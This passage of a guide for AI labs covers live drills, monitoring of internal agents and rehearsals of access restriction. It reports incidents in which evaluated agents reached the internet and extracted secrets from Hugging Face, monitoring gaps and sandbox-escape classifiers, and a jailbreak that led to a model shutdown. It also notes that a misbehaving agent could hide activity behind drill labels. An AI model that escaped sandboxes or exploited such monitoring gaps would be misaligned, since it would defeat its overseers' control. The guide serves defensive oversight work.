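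A dry run will miss some of these faults, since even a careful copy differs from the live system. Basiri and colleagues point out, for example, that simulated users don't behave like real ones. A live drill avoids that problem but can do real damage, so most of the work goes into limiting the damage beforehand.

### The procedure

1. Write down what should happen, with numbers.
2. Choose the smallest blast radius that can test the prediction. The blast radius is everything the drill could disturb if it went wrong, including users, systems and work in progress.
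3. Set abort conditions, which are measurable signs that the drill must stop, and name the person who may call them.
4. Rehearse the undo step.
5. Tell the security and on-call staff.
6. Run the drill.
7. Restore the system.
8. Confirm that it is behaving normally.

It helps to make a specific prediction before a live game day, such as "the alert reaches the on-call engineer's phone within five minutes". In their longer guide to chaos engineering, Basiri and colleagues warn against disturbing a system just to "see what happens", because it is hard to draw conclusions without knowing what to look for.

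**The blast radius** depends on the prediction being tested. One job is enough to test whether a password works, but not whether the logging system can handle thousands of jobs reconnecting at once.

**Abort conditions** need a numeric threshold, because people watching a drill go wrong are tempted to give it another minute. The guide's example is to stop when 5% or more of requests fail to get a response. The data must also be current. The most recent data in Netflix's main measurement system was typically five minutes old, so Netflix built a separate feed that updated every second (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019, *Automating chaos experiments in production*). In a 15-minute drill, a five-minute delay means damage could go unseen for a third of the drill.

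The person who may call an abort should watch those figures and do nothing else. Letting anybody stop the drill is safer still. Amazon Search, the group behind product search on Amazon's sites and apps, has a single control that immediately halts all its experiments. Anyone in the group may use it if they suspect an experiment is hurting customers, according to Adrian (2023) in *Engineering Resilience*.

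**The undo step** has to be ready before the drill starts, because the drill may disable it. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Meta, caused by a faulty update to the scheduler, the software that starts and stops jobs in a data centre. The scheduler began stopping jobs that should have kept running, including one that it needed itself. It then broke down, and engineers couldn't reverse the update in the normal way because that required a working scheduler. They recovered with a separate tool that Meta had built and tested for such a case. Meta now makes its engineers practise with the tool because they rarely need it in a real incident.

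**Telling people** includes getting the owner's consent, as for any drill, and agreeing on a time. Netflix's platform runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 and 5, and never while engineers are redirecting traffic away from a troubled region. Amazon Search doesn't run them during big sales or incidents. A lab could avoid the week of a model launch.

**Restoring the system and confirming its recovery** are separate steps because a system can look repaired while errors continue. Amazon Search compares the rate of errors and delays before and after an experiment, and counts the experiment as failed if they don't match. An AI lab should also check that the organisers have removed their test jobs and temporary permissions, and that any backlog has cleared.

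### From a test copy to the full system

Basiri and colleagues' guide recommends starting small and widening the scope only after a success. The stages below adapt its sequence to a lab's internal agents.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What justifies moving to it |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Wrong commands, or an undo step that fails | Another engineer has reviewed the plan |
| One planted job on the live system | Expired credentials and misdirected alerts | The drill and its undo both worked on the copy |
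| 1% of real jobs, spread across all machines | Effects on people's real work | The planted job behaved as predicted |
| 1% of real jobs, gathered on a few machines | Overload and full queues | Failures stayed normal, and somebody has explained every surprise |
| All jobs | Limits that appear only at full scale | Trouble stayed on those few machines, and the remaining question is about scale |

The two 1% stages test different things. If the affected jobs are spread out, each machine gets only an occasional fault, which it can usually handle. If the organisers gather the same jobs on a few machines, those machines face something close to a full failure while the rest of the system keeps running.

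Most drills can stop before the last stage. The exceptions are drills for faults that depend on the system's size, like the one that locked OpenAI's engineers out of their largest clusters in 2024 after a successful trial on a smaller one. Even then, preparation can take years. On 18 November 2021, Dropbox physically unplugged its San Jose data centre from the rest of its network, and the service stayed up. Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham (2022), in *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness*, attribute this to more than a year's work by their team and more than six years' work across the company.

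### A worked example

Suppose the five-person team wants to know whether anyone would notice if its monitor stopped receiving records from some of the agents. The team has tested this failure on a test copy and with one planted job, and the owners of the logging system have agreed to a live drill on Tuesday at 11:00.

Staff start about 3,000 agent jobs in a typical 15 minutes, and most finish within a few minutes. The team will pick 1% of the new jobs at random, about 30, and divert their records from the monitor to a separate store. It will leave another 30 untouched as a comparison group. The team predicts that the 30 diverted jobs will run as usual, and that an alert about missing records will reach the security team's on-call phone within five minutes.

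Nobody will be watching those 30 jobs during the drill, which is a risk. The team therefore excludes any job that can reach customers' data or the open internet, and has the monitor read the stored records afterwards. The team also keeps its plan where the agents can't read it.

The main abort condition is a number of failed jobs. About 4% of jobs fail on an ordinary day, so the team should expect 30 × 0.04 = 1.2 failures even if the drill does no harm. If each job fails independently, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, and the team can work out how often a harmless drill would trigger each possible limit:

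- With a limit of three failures, about 12% of harmless drills would stop early.
- With a limit of five failures, about 0.6% would.

The team chooses five. Netflix also found in practice that a single faulty device that kept producing errors could make a harmless experiment look dangerous, so its engineers had to substantially raise the error threshold for stopping experiments automatically.

However, a higher limit misses more real harm. If diverting the records made half the jobs fail, the drill would almost certainly reach five failures. If it raised the failure rate to 20%, the drill would reach five about 75% of the time, and at 10%, only about 18% of the time. A drill with fewer than five failures is therefore good evidence against a severe problem, but it could easily miss a modest one. Ten drills would make a modest problem easier to detect, because they would cover 300 jobs, and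 a 10% failure rate would produce about 30 failures instead of the usual 12.

The team also agrees to stop if a drill job triggers any other security alert, if a real incident begins anywhere in the company, or if the failure count hasn't updated for a minute. One member runs the commands while another watches the count and can call the abort.

The drill may last at most 15 minutes. The rule that diverts the records expires automatically at 11:15, so the drill ends even if the operator's laptop fails. Amazon Search has a similar principle that an experiment should stop itself without needing an outside signal.

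The morning might go like this:

- **11:00** The team diverts the records.
- **11:04** The logging system sends an alert, but no phone rings.
- **11:11** A team member finds the alert in the channel of a group that the company dissolved in the spring.
- **11:15** The rule expires, and new records reach the monitor again.
- **11:40** The monitor finishes reading the stored records. One of the 30 jobs has failed, for an unrelated reason, and the failure rate across all jobs is still about 4%.

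The jobs ran as predicted, but the alert didn't reach the right person. The team should correct the alert's destination and repeat the drill at 1%, because a larger share would put more people's work at risk before the fault was fixed. If all 30 jobs had failed, up to 30 colleagues would have had to restart a short task, and the team can state this worst case when it asks for permission.

### What happened at Amazon, Google, Twilio and Netflix

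Amazon Search began its game days after some customers' searches failed at the peak of a large sale. Before the sale, its engineers had measured how much traffic each service could handle, added a safety margin and bought capacity to match. But the bottleneck had moved from the servers that hold the product indexes to the component that combines their results, and nobody had noticed. Adrian says no single engineer understood all the system's limits by then. The group's first GameDay on the live system was therefore a load test of the whole service, with artificial traffic and no deliberate faults.

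The group used its load tools only a few times a year, and between uses the artificial traffic drifted away from real customer behavior. So it automated the exercises and later added deliberate faults. It now also tests its emergency levers, such as switching off features to reduce load. Each experiment must succeed at least once every 30 days, and managers see a red mark when one is overdue. An emergency lever is close to what this guide calls an intervention, so the 30-day rule is a useful model for a lab. Adrian gives no figures for outages prevented, but the original failure shows that testing each part separately can miss a weakness in the whole.

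Haney lists four rules for Google's DiRT exercises: real emergencies take priority over simulated ones, staff label messages clearly, outside users must not be affected, and people otherwise respond as they would to a real emergency. Engineers from several teams review each test and the plan for reversing it. During the event, technical experts in a command centre follow every test and reverse any that goes wrong. Even so, *Weathering the Unexpected* reports that DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue, so Google evidently does not always keep outside users unaffected.

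Haney also gives a harder case, in which a simulated network failure cuts a European office off from files it needs to meet a real legal deadline. He asks whether the organisers should restore that office's access at once. A lab should settle such exemptions before the drill, because someone facing a real deadline won't want to debate how realistic the drill should be.

After its first game day, Bruce Wong's team at Twilio held one in every sprint, a short planning cycle. Each took place just before the planning meeting, so that the engineers could weigh repairs against new features. After the launch, traffic grew fiftyfold in two weeks without trouble. When a whole Amazon cloud region later failed, the system degraded exactly as designed, and the team's review produced "zero surprises and zero follow-up items", according to Wong and Burns. Other teams can easily copy the schedule, but the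 results are limited evidence that the drills helped, because the team was reporting on itself and nobody knows how it would have done without them.

The Netflix case has more outside evidence. Chaos Kong, Netflix's monthly rehearsal for losing a cloud region, tested the prediction that redirecting users would barely change the number of videos started per second. On 20 September 2015, a real failure began in Amazon's region in the eastern United States. *Amazon explains database glitch that impacted big customers* (Darrow, 2015) reports that a brief network disruption affected some of the servers running an Amazon database. Amazon's status page, quoted by Cloud Academy, reported high error rates from 2:13 to 8:15 a.m. Pacific time.

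TechRepublic's *AWS outage* says Netflix quickly redirected its traffic to an unaffected region, as it had practised each month. The outage still affected Netflix, which Darrow names among the customers that had problems and Cloud Academy lists among the sites that suffered delays or outages.

Netflix's rehearsed procedure worked when the company needed it, but this case can't establish how much the rehearsals contributed. Netflix also kept copies of its data in several regions, and redirecting users would have achieved little without them. Comparing this incident with Christmas Eve 2012, when trouble in one Amazon region caused a significant Netflix outage, doesn't isolate the effect of rehearsal either if Netflix changed both its systems and its practices between the two incidents.

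The 2015 failure also happened to resemble the drill, but an earlier Amazon maintenance event did not. Wong, who was then at Netflix, told InfoQ (2014) that comparing that event with the company's exercises was like comparing "apples and oranges". In its exercises, Netflix moved traffic away from the affected zone or region, but during the maintenance it kept sending traffic there. The company had practised losing a third of its machines at once, but not losing a tenth of them one by one over several days. An AI lab that practises stopping one agent at noon has similarly little evidence that it could stop a group of agents that spreads slowly over a weekend.

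### How a live drill does harm

The most obvious danger is that the disruption spreads or continues after the drill. Netflix has had to make emergency stops when experiments meant for a small percentage of users reached more. Basiri and colleagues' guide mentions a far worse case, the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which began with a test of a backup power source for the reactor's coolant pumps. The main protections are a small blast radius and an undo step that doesn't depend on the disturbed system. Limits also have to apply to all drills together, since two teams may each choose a 1% disruption, harmless on its own, for the same morning. Netflix limits its experiments to 5% of traffic in any region at one time.

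**A real incident can look like part of the exercise.** An on-call engineer who knows a drill is scheduled for 11:00 may ignore a genuine alert at 11:05. *Game day*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, therefore tells organisers to keep watching the real system and end the exercise if a real incident occurs.

The team also needs a code word for real emergencies, because an actor in a drill might say "this is not a drill". The team can choose an unusual word, such as "cobalt", tell everyone involved, and keep it out of every script. Anyone can stop the drill by saying the word, without first proving that the emergency is real.

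**People can mistake exercise data for reality.** On 9 November 1979, staff at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain site in Colorado were testing new warning software with a simulated world war. NORAD is the joint US and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to use an offline backup system. But the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* recounts that for three minutes the test data reached the live side of the computer system, and screens showed a missile attack that didn't exist.

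Accounts differ on what followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists says nuclear missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* cites a US diplomatic account from the time, which says that air-defence planes took off without nuclear weapons and that no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert status. According to that account, the error was discovered in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation says NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way.

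NORAD could catch the mistake because it had other evidence to check. According to a U.S. Senate report, satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and ground radars separately tracked the missile itself. In 1979 the satellite data did not confirm an attack. Lab staff should also be able to check an alarm against a source that the drill doesn't feed, such as the network log. In 1985 testimony, GAO, the auditor of the U.S. Congress, blamed several false warnings on a faulty 46-cent chip and "lax test procedures". The fixes, including better test facilities, cost more than $16 million.

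### Labels and credentials

The word "exercise" is enough to label messages in a tabletop drill, but a live drill also needs a label that software can read. Amazon Search marks its artificial traffic as robot traffic so that the traffic doesn't distort the company's sales figures. The example team could give its drill a number, attach the number to each affected job and include it in every alert about those jobs.

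A visible label makes the drill less realistic, because people react differently when they know they are being tested. As a compromise, AWS suggests telling staff the date and which systems are involved, but not which events to expect or when. The example team could put the drill number in the details of an alert instead of its headline, so the on-call engineer still has to open the alert. The measured response time will probably still be shorter than in a real emergency, because the engineer knows a drill is coming.

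A label can also disappear when somebody copies or summarises the message. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical case in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third proposes a response. By then, nothing shows that the strike was invented. Labs that use models to summarise their incident channels could have the same problem. The article recommends removing a label during a test to see whether anyone, or any later check, catches the mistake.

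Staff could also mistake a real incident for a drill. If they learn to ignore anything marked as a drill, an attacker or a misbehaving agent could hide real activity by adding the mark. Responders should therefore check the drill number against a list that agents can't edit, and treat an unlisted number as an alarm.

Finally, the organisers should use credentials created for the drill, which permit only the agreed actions on the agreed jobs and expire when the drill ends. If they don't expire, a permission created to test a safety measure may remain for months as a way around it. In the example, the operator's access would end at 11:15, along with the rule that diverts the records, while a separate account would keep the power to restore them. The next morning, someone should try the old credentials to check that they no longer work.

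## Rehearsing the switching-on of a monitor

In the example game day, the logging system noticed the missing records within four minutes, but its alert went to a channel nobody read. A team can switch on a monitor and end up in the same position, with working software and nobody any safer. A monitor protects something only when five conditions hold:

1. The records of what agents do reach the monitor.
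2. The monitor reads them soon enough to matter.
3. Its flags reach a person.
4. That person can judge whether a flag is serious.
5. Someone may act on the judgement.

The acceptable delay depends on the danger. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's systems about three days later, on 11 July. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that staff almost always review transcripts within a week. A week may be quick enough to catch an agent that is slowly spoiling a research project, but it would have been too slow to catch the July agents before they extracted secrets.

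### The gaps at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was already monitoring some of its agents before July 2026, but not the ones that attacked Hugging Face. It gives two explanations in the technical report. The evaluation was meant to measure the models' full hacking ability, so OpenAI ran it without the classifiers, system prompts and automatic reviewer that it uses in its products. OpenAI also had a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, but used it mainly on staff's coding agents rather than on research workloads such as training and evaluation.

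The first explanation doesn't justify the missing monitor. A safeguard that blocks attacks would spoil a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that only reads and sends alerts wouldn't affect the score. When a lab exempts a workload from its safeguards, it should check whether the exemption needs to include monitoring.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Neither this claim nor the company's replay of the incident covers what the people paged would have done. On-call staff had let the evaluation continue after an earlier alert, on 27 June, so another alert might not have stopped the agents either.

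OpenAI plans to monitor every workload that gives a model tools. It says it has already extended monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people it pages can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also working on ending an evaluation automatically when nobody answers. Other labs could copy the pause rule before they have any of the software, because it sets in advance what reviewers do when unsure.

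Anthropic found a similar gap. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from 31 August 2026, it admitted that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. In a letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, noted that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and the office doubted that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

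Anthropic has since built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has added a similar classifier to its higher-risk training environments. It has also extended its offline monitoring, which analyzes transcripts after an agent has acted, to most other internal use of frontier agents. Earlier coverage had been uneven. rud.is (2026), a blog that examined Anthropic's August Risk Report, lists monitoring rates that range from all of one kind of traffic to 0.02% of the remaining traffic.

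### A drill in four stages

If the five-person team wants to be able to extend its monitor to agents it doesn't yet cover, such as those in evaluations, it can rehearse the change in stages, each requiring more from other people.

| Stage | What it tests | What it costs other teams |
|---|---|---|
| Replay stored logs | Whether the monitor can read the records and recognise past trouble, and how much it flags | Log owners supply a copy, and privacy staff approve its use |
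| Run on live traffic, only recording | Whether all the records arrive, and whether the monitor keeps up | Serving engineers add a feed and watch for slowdowns |
| Send flags to reviewers | Whether people receive, understand and correctly judge the flags | Security staff spend hours reading |
| Let flags pause work | Whether someone acts, and how work restarts | Researchers lose time to mistaken pauses |

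A replay can happen at any time without disturbing running work. Anthropic ran one after its incidents. A simple scan searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million to Claude for closer review. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe.

But a replay covers only the records someone gives it. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set in which the model also had internet access. The company found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident, from January. So the team should compare its stored logs with an independent list of runs, such as the scheduler's.

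Anthropic also tested its monitors on the three main incidents. The new live blockers reliably caught the behaviour, but the new offline monitors missed the incident that worried the company most. A team that replays only one famous case could easily overrate its monitor.

Replays can be expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a study of how outside evaluators can work inside labs, reports that METR and Redwood Research's review of the Hugging Face incident included an AI-assisted analysis of roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, which cost about $400,000 in API credits. The five should start with a few hundred transcripts and estimate the full cost from those before asking for more.

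Once the monitor runs on live traffic, the team compares the number of runs the scheduler started with the number that sent records to the monitor. If those counts were 200,000 and 188,000 yesterday, the 12,000 missing runs matter more than any flag. The monitor's dashboard won't show them, because it covers only the records that arrived. Engineers should add the feed to a few machines at a time, to avoid a lockout like OpenAI's in 2024.

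A monitor that only records might still flag a real problem, so someone should agree to read its most serious flags every day. Otherwise, the company may later find that the monitor had recorded a warning nobody read.

Before sending new flags to reviewers, the team can look at how reviewers handled old ones. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators check whether past flags reached suitable reviewers quickly enough to prevent harm. The team also needs to check the reviewers' judgement. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct flags about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The team could give two reviewers the same 20 flags separately and discuss every disagreement.

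When the monitor's flags begin to pause work, the team should test them first on its own planted jobs, then on jobs from colleagues who volunteer. If the monitor pauses ten runs a day, nine of them mistakenly, and staff take half an hour to clear each one, researchers lose 4.5 hours of agent time a day to false alarms. Some will ask for exemptions, so the drill should also test who may grant one and when it expires.

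### Following a test event

A test event is a harmless action that the monitor should flag. For example, the team might run a scripted job that opens a file of fake passwords in a folder made for the drill. The owners of the job platform, the logs and the alert queue agree to the test beforehand, and the security team has the drill number on its list. The number appears in the alert's details but not in the text the monitor scores, so that it doesn't affect the score.

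The job must run where ordinary jobs run. If the team handed the record straight to the monitor, the drill would not test whether logs reach it.

Other fields test their staff this way. Pistillo and colleagues, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images, and that clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They have seeded failures into agents' records to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but they know of no published test of the people who review the flags.

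The team notes the time at every point, after checking that the different systems' clocks agree. An invented result might look like this:

| Time | What happens | Source of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The job opens the fake password file | Job log |
| 10:03 | The record reaches the monitor | Monitor's intake log |
| 10:09 | The monitor raises a flag | Monitor's output |
| 10:10 | The alert enters the reviewers' queue | Queue |
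| 10:34 | A reviewer opens it but lacks permission to read the transcript | Reviewer's note |
| 10:58 | A colleague with permission reads it and judges it serious | Colleague's note |
| 11:16 | The manager who may pause jobs orders a pause | Chat message |
| 11:18 | The job stops | Job log |

The sequence takes 78 minutes, but the software accounts for only 12 of them, so a faster monitor would save a few minutes at best. Giving the first reviewer permission to read the transcript could save up to 24 minutes, and letting reviewers order a short pause could save another 18.

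Pistillo and colleagues divide such a sequence into three delays: from the action to the flag, from the flag to review, and from review to the remedy. In the example, these are 9, 25 and 44 minutes. In OpenAI's September incident, the first two delays totaled about 18 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a lab left out the third delay, its response would appear far faster than it was.

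A single event measures delays, but the team needs many to estimate how often the process works. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that companies report these figures:

- the share of model output that they monitor
- the share of test transcripts that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

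The first three shares multiply. Suppose the monitor receives 95% of runs and flags 90% of the bad ones it sees, an automatic filter passes on 70% of those flags, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they read. The chance that a bad run is escalated is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 48%. GovAI complains that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag test transcripts, which is the 90% in this example, but not how many of those flags survive the later filters, which readers would need to calculate the 48%.

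GovAI warns that these estimates are informative only if the tests resemble real attacks. Opening a file called "passwords" is an easy case.

### How many flags people can read

A monitor can pass every test and still overwhelm its reviewers. Suppose the team's monitor covers 200,000 agent runs a day and flags 0.5% of them:

200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000 flags a day

If each flag takes 4 minutes to read, 1,000 flags a day take 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours, to review. The security team can spare 12 reviewer-hours a day, enough for 12 × 60 ÷ 4 = 180 flags. The monitor must therefore flag no more than 180 of the 200,000 runs, or 0.09%, unless software sorts the flags first.

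The 0.5% is invented, but the problem remains at more realistic rates. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitoring flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. At that rate, the example team would get 200 to 400 flags a day, which take 13 to 27 hours to read. OpenAI has reported far fewer alerts. According to IT Brief UK, its coding monitor produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or roughly seven a day, from tens of millions of agent trajectories. Many of those alerts came from the company's own deliberate tests. The low alert rate alone doesn't show whether agents seldom misbehave or the monitor misses a lot.

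The simplest way to reduce the reviewers' load is to raise the threshold. Many monitors give each run a suspicion score and flag those above a chosen value. Suppose 20 of the day's runs deserve attention. At the original threshold, the monitor flags 1,000 runs, including 18 of those 20. At the higher threshold, it might flag 180, including 11 of the 20. The reviewers' work becomes less tedious, since about one flag in 16 is now real instead of one in 56. But they no longer see the other seven runs, which scored lower but may be just as harmful.

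The team could instead keep the low threshold and have a second program choose which 180 flags people read. If those 180 include 14 of the 18 real cases, this does better than the higher threshold. Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of sorting. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues quote the company as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the automatic summaries and human review that follow the flags.

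A lab can check the sorter by reserving 10 of the 180 daily places for flags picked at random from those the sorter discarded. Reading them takes only 40 minutes a day, and after a month reviewers will have seen about 300. If several turn out to be serious, the sorter needs repair.

A team that plans for exactly 180 flags a day also has no spare capacity when more arrive. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to clear at 50 a week, though they accept that staff could work faster in an emergency. If the example team usually gets 120 flags a day, it can handle 60 extra, so a surge of 1,000 would take 17 days to clear. The team can rehearse a surge by putting 300 old flags in a test queue and giving one reviewer an hour. The reviewer will have time for about 15, and the team can see how they choose them.

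### Dependencies the runbook may omit

Log retention matters more when there is a backlog. If the logging system deletes transcripts after 14 days, a reviewer who reaches a flag on day 17 cannot read the transcript behind it. The team could ask the log owners to keep any flagged transcript until someone has closed the flag.

Privacy rules can prevent a company from using a working monitor. Legal staff may have approved the logs for fixing software faults but not for finding misconduct. Some transcripts also contain customers' text or employees' private messages. Before an emergency, the five should ask for written approval that states which records the monitor may read, who may see the flags and how long the company keeps them. A replay on a small sample gives legal staff an example to examine.

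Workloads outside the standard platform are easy to overlook because the usual coverage figures exclude them. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic's figure applies to its most-used internal platform, while OpenAI reports covering "most" deployment settings. In an extreme case involving a different safeguard, the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A harmless test prompt sent through the contractors' system each week would probably have exposed the gap early.

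The team should therefore run a test event on every platform where agents work, including those of outside partners. Anthropic now asks organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor continuously, alert a person and end the exercise if a model goes out of bounds. The team can reasonably ask a partner that has agreed to this for the times from one test event.

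Finally, reviewers may lack clearance to read the logs, as in the example timeline. This is most likely with secret projects and unreleased models. Each project could name a cleared reviewer and a deputy for nights and holidays. At least one cleared reviewer should come from another team, so that people on the project aren't the only ones deciding whether to interrupt their own work.

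## Rehearsing a restriction of access

A reviewer who thinks a monitor's flag is serious may want to cut off someone's access to a model without interrupting other users. How hard this is depends largely on how the order describes the people it covers. An engineer can quickly block a named account, but if the order covers all foreign nationals, the engineer first has to find out which users those are. Anthropic couldn't do that in time on 12 June 2026.

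### Five forms of restriction

| Who or what loses access | What the lab must know | Where the switch usually sits |
|---|---|---|
| One user or customer | Every account and key that belongs to them | The account system, and any cloud company that resells the model to them |
| A group or country | A fact about each user, such as location, employer or citizenship | Account records and network filters, if they hold that fact |
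| One capability, such as writing attack code | Which requests are dangerous | A classifier (a smaller program that screens requests) in front of the model |
| Staff in certain roles | Who holds each role today, and which automated accounts they run | Internal tools and the staff directory |
| Everyone | Every route to the model | The serving system, cloud resellers and internal tools |

Cutting off one customer is usually the simplest restriction. Some weeks before the June order, the US government asked Anthropic to end a telecommunications company's access to its restricted Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that Anthropic did so quickly. Anthropic already had a list of approved organisations. But a customer may hold several accounts, or also buy the model through a cloud company.

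A lab needs more information to enforce a rule about groups or countries. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China. A lab can roughly enforce such a rule by checking where a connection comes from, but software can disguise that location, and the location doesn't reveal the user's citizenship. Admitting a short list of approved users is easier than excluding a category, because the lab then needs information only about the people it admits. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government asked OpenAI for this kind of restriction, limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

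To restrict a capability, a lab needs to identify requests for it rather than particular users. On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the public, has classifiers that pass dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners, has fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept this division for their successors in September. A lab can restrict a capability this way at short notice only if it already has a suitable classifier.

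Companies that buy models are more familiar with restricting staff access. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because Anthropic required prompts and answers to be stored for 30 days, according to Runtime's *Anthropic's Fable a cautionary tale*. At a lab, removing someone from the access list may not be enough, because an agent they started can keep running under a shared account.

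Cloud resellers add ways to reach a model, and the lab's own staff may not know them well. When AWS began selling Fable 5, customers could call it through two endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) in its Bedrock service. They could also use a "global" setting or a separate Claude platform. AWS's *Simplified model access in Amazon Bedrock* explains that customers now get many models automatically and limit them through their ordinary AWS permissions, although Fable 5 also required them to opt in to data sharing. The reseller and each customer therefore have separate controls over access.

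### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 11 June, Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The next day's events, in Eastern Time, were as follows:

- **1 p.m.** The government phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.
- **5:21 p.m.** A written directive arrived. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives this time and explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees.
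- **8:50 p.m.** Anthropic's status page announced that the company had suspended access. This time comes from Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), a copy of the notice, and assumes that the copy uses Universal Time.
- **9:01 p.m.** The software developer Simon Willison could still use Fable 5 on Anthropic's website and in its coding tool.
- **9:26 p.m.** AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026) preserves the notice.
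- **9:59 p.m.** Willison's access ended. He had written a program that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute, and its last success was at 9:57.

According to the log in Willison (2026), *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, his access ended 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive and almost nine hours after the phone call. Other reports differ only slightly. Herrera and Nolan say the letter came just after 5 p.m., Axios says about 5:30, and both say the models were gone by about 10 p.m.

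Officials defended the order by saying that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same things.

The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". This suggests that Anthropic lacked the necessary facts about most of its users, though nobody outside the company has examined its records to confirm it. Anthropic may also have seen a total block as the legally safest choice, since the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

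To sort its users, Anthropic would have needed to know each person's location and residence status, not just their citizenship. The letter, as News Times (2026) quotes it, required a licence for exports to "any destination worldwide" as well as to any foreign person. Read literally, that covered an American working in Paris. A permanent US resident was exempt, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*. Anthropic would also have needed to know who was using each company's key, which a team in several countries might share.

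### Interpreting the delay

The 4 hours and 38 minutes don't measure how fast Anthropic can switch off a model. Lawyers presumably had to interpret the letter, and executives were arguing with officials that day. No public account separates that deliberation from the technical work or shows when the engineers were told to begin. Their work may have taken anywhere from ten minutes to four hours, and they may have started preparing after the 1 p.m. call.

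If the status notice went out at 8:50, Willison's access outlasted it by 69 minutes. Anthropic may have posted the notice before applying the block, or the block may have spread gradually. Willison tested only his own access, so other customers may have lost theirs earlier or later. For more than an hour, anyone relying on the notice would have believed the models were off while Willison could still use them. A short program running outside the company gave better evidence, and a lab can easily run one of its own.

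An order that covers staff could also remove the people needed to carry it out. The directive concerned access to the models, not to the controls that switch them off, but an engineer normally checks a block by trying to use the model. If the block has failed, a foreign engineer who makes that check gets the access that the order forbids, so a cautious lawyer might take the engineer off the job. Nothing published shows that this delayed Anthropic, but a drill could easily include it.

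### The effect on customers and the return of access

Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. GitHub (2026) suspended it in its Copilot programming assistant the same day and apologised. Customers who had been using Mythos 5 to find weaknesses in their own software also lost access. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that one customer, a company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

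Other Claude models kept working, so many customers could switch, but switching can cause faults of its own. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, Kondratiuk (2026) describes running an important workflow on a backup model the next day and finding that parts of it broke. A reader of the post was most worried by a step that did nothing and reported no error. Unlike an outage, which a customer notices at once, that fault may go unnoticed for weeks.

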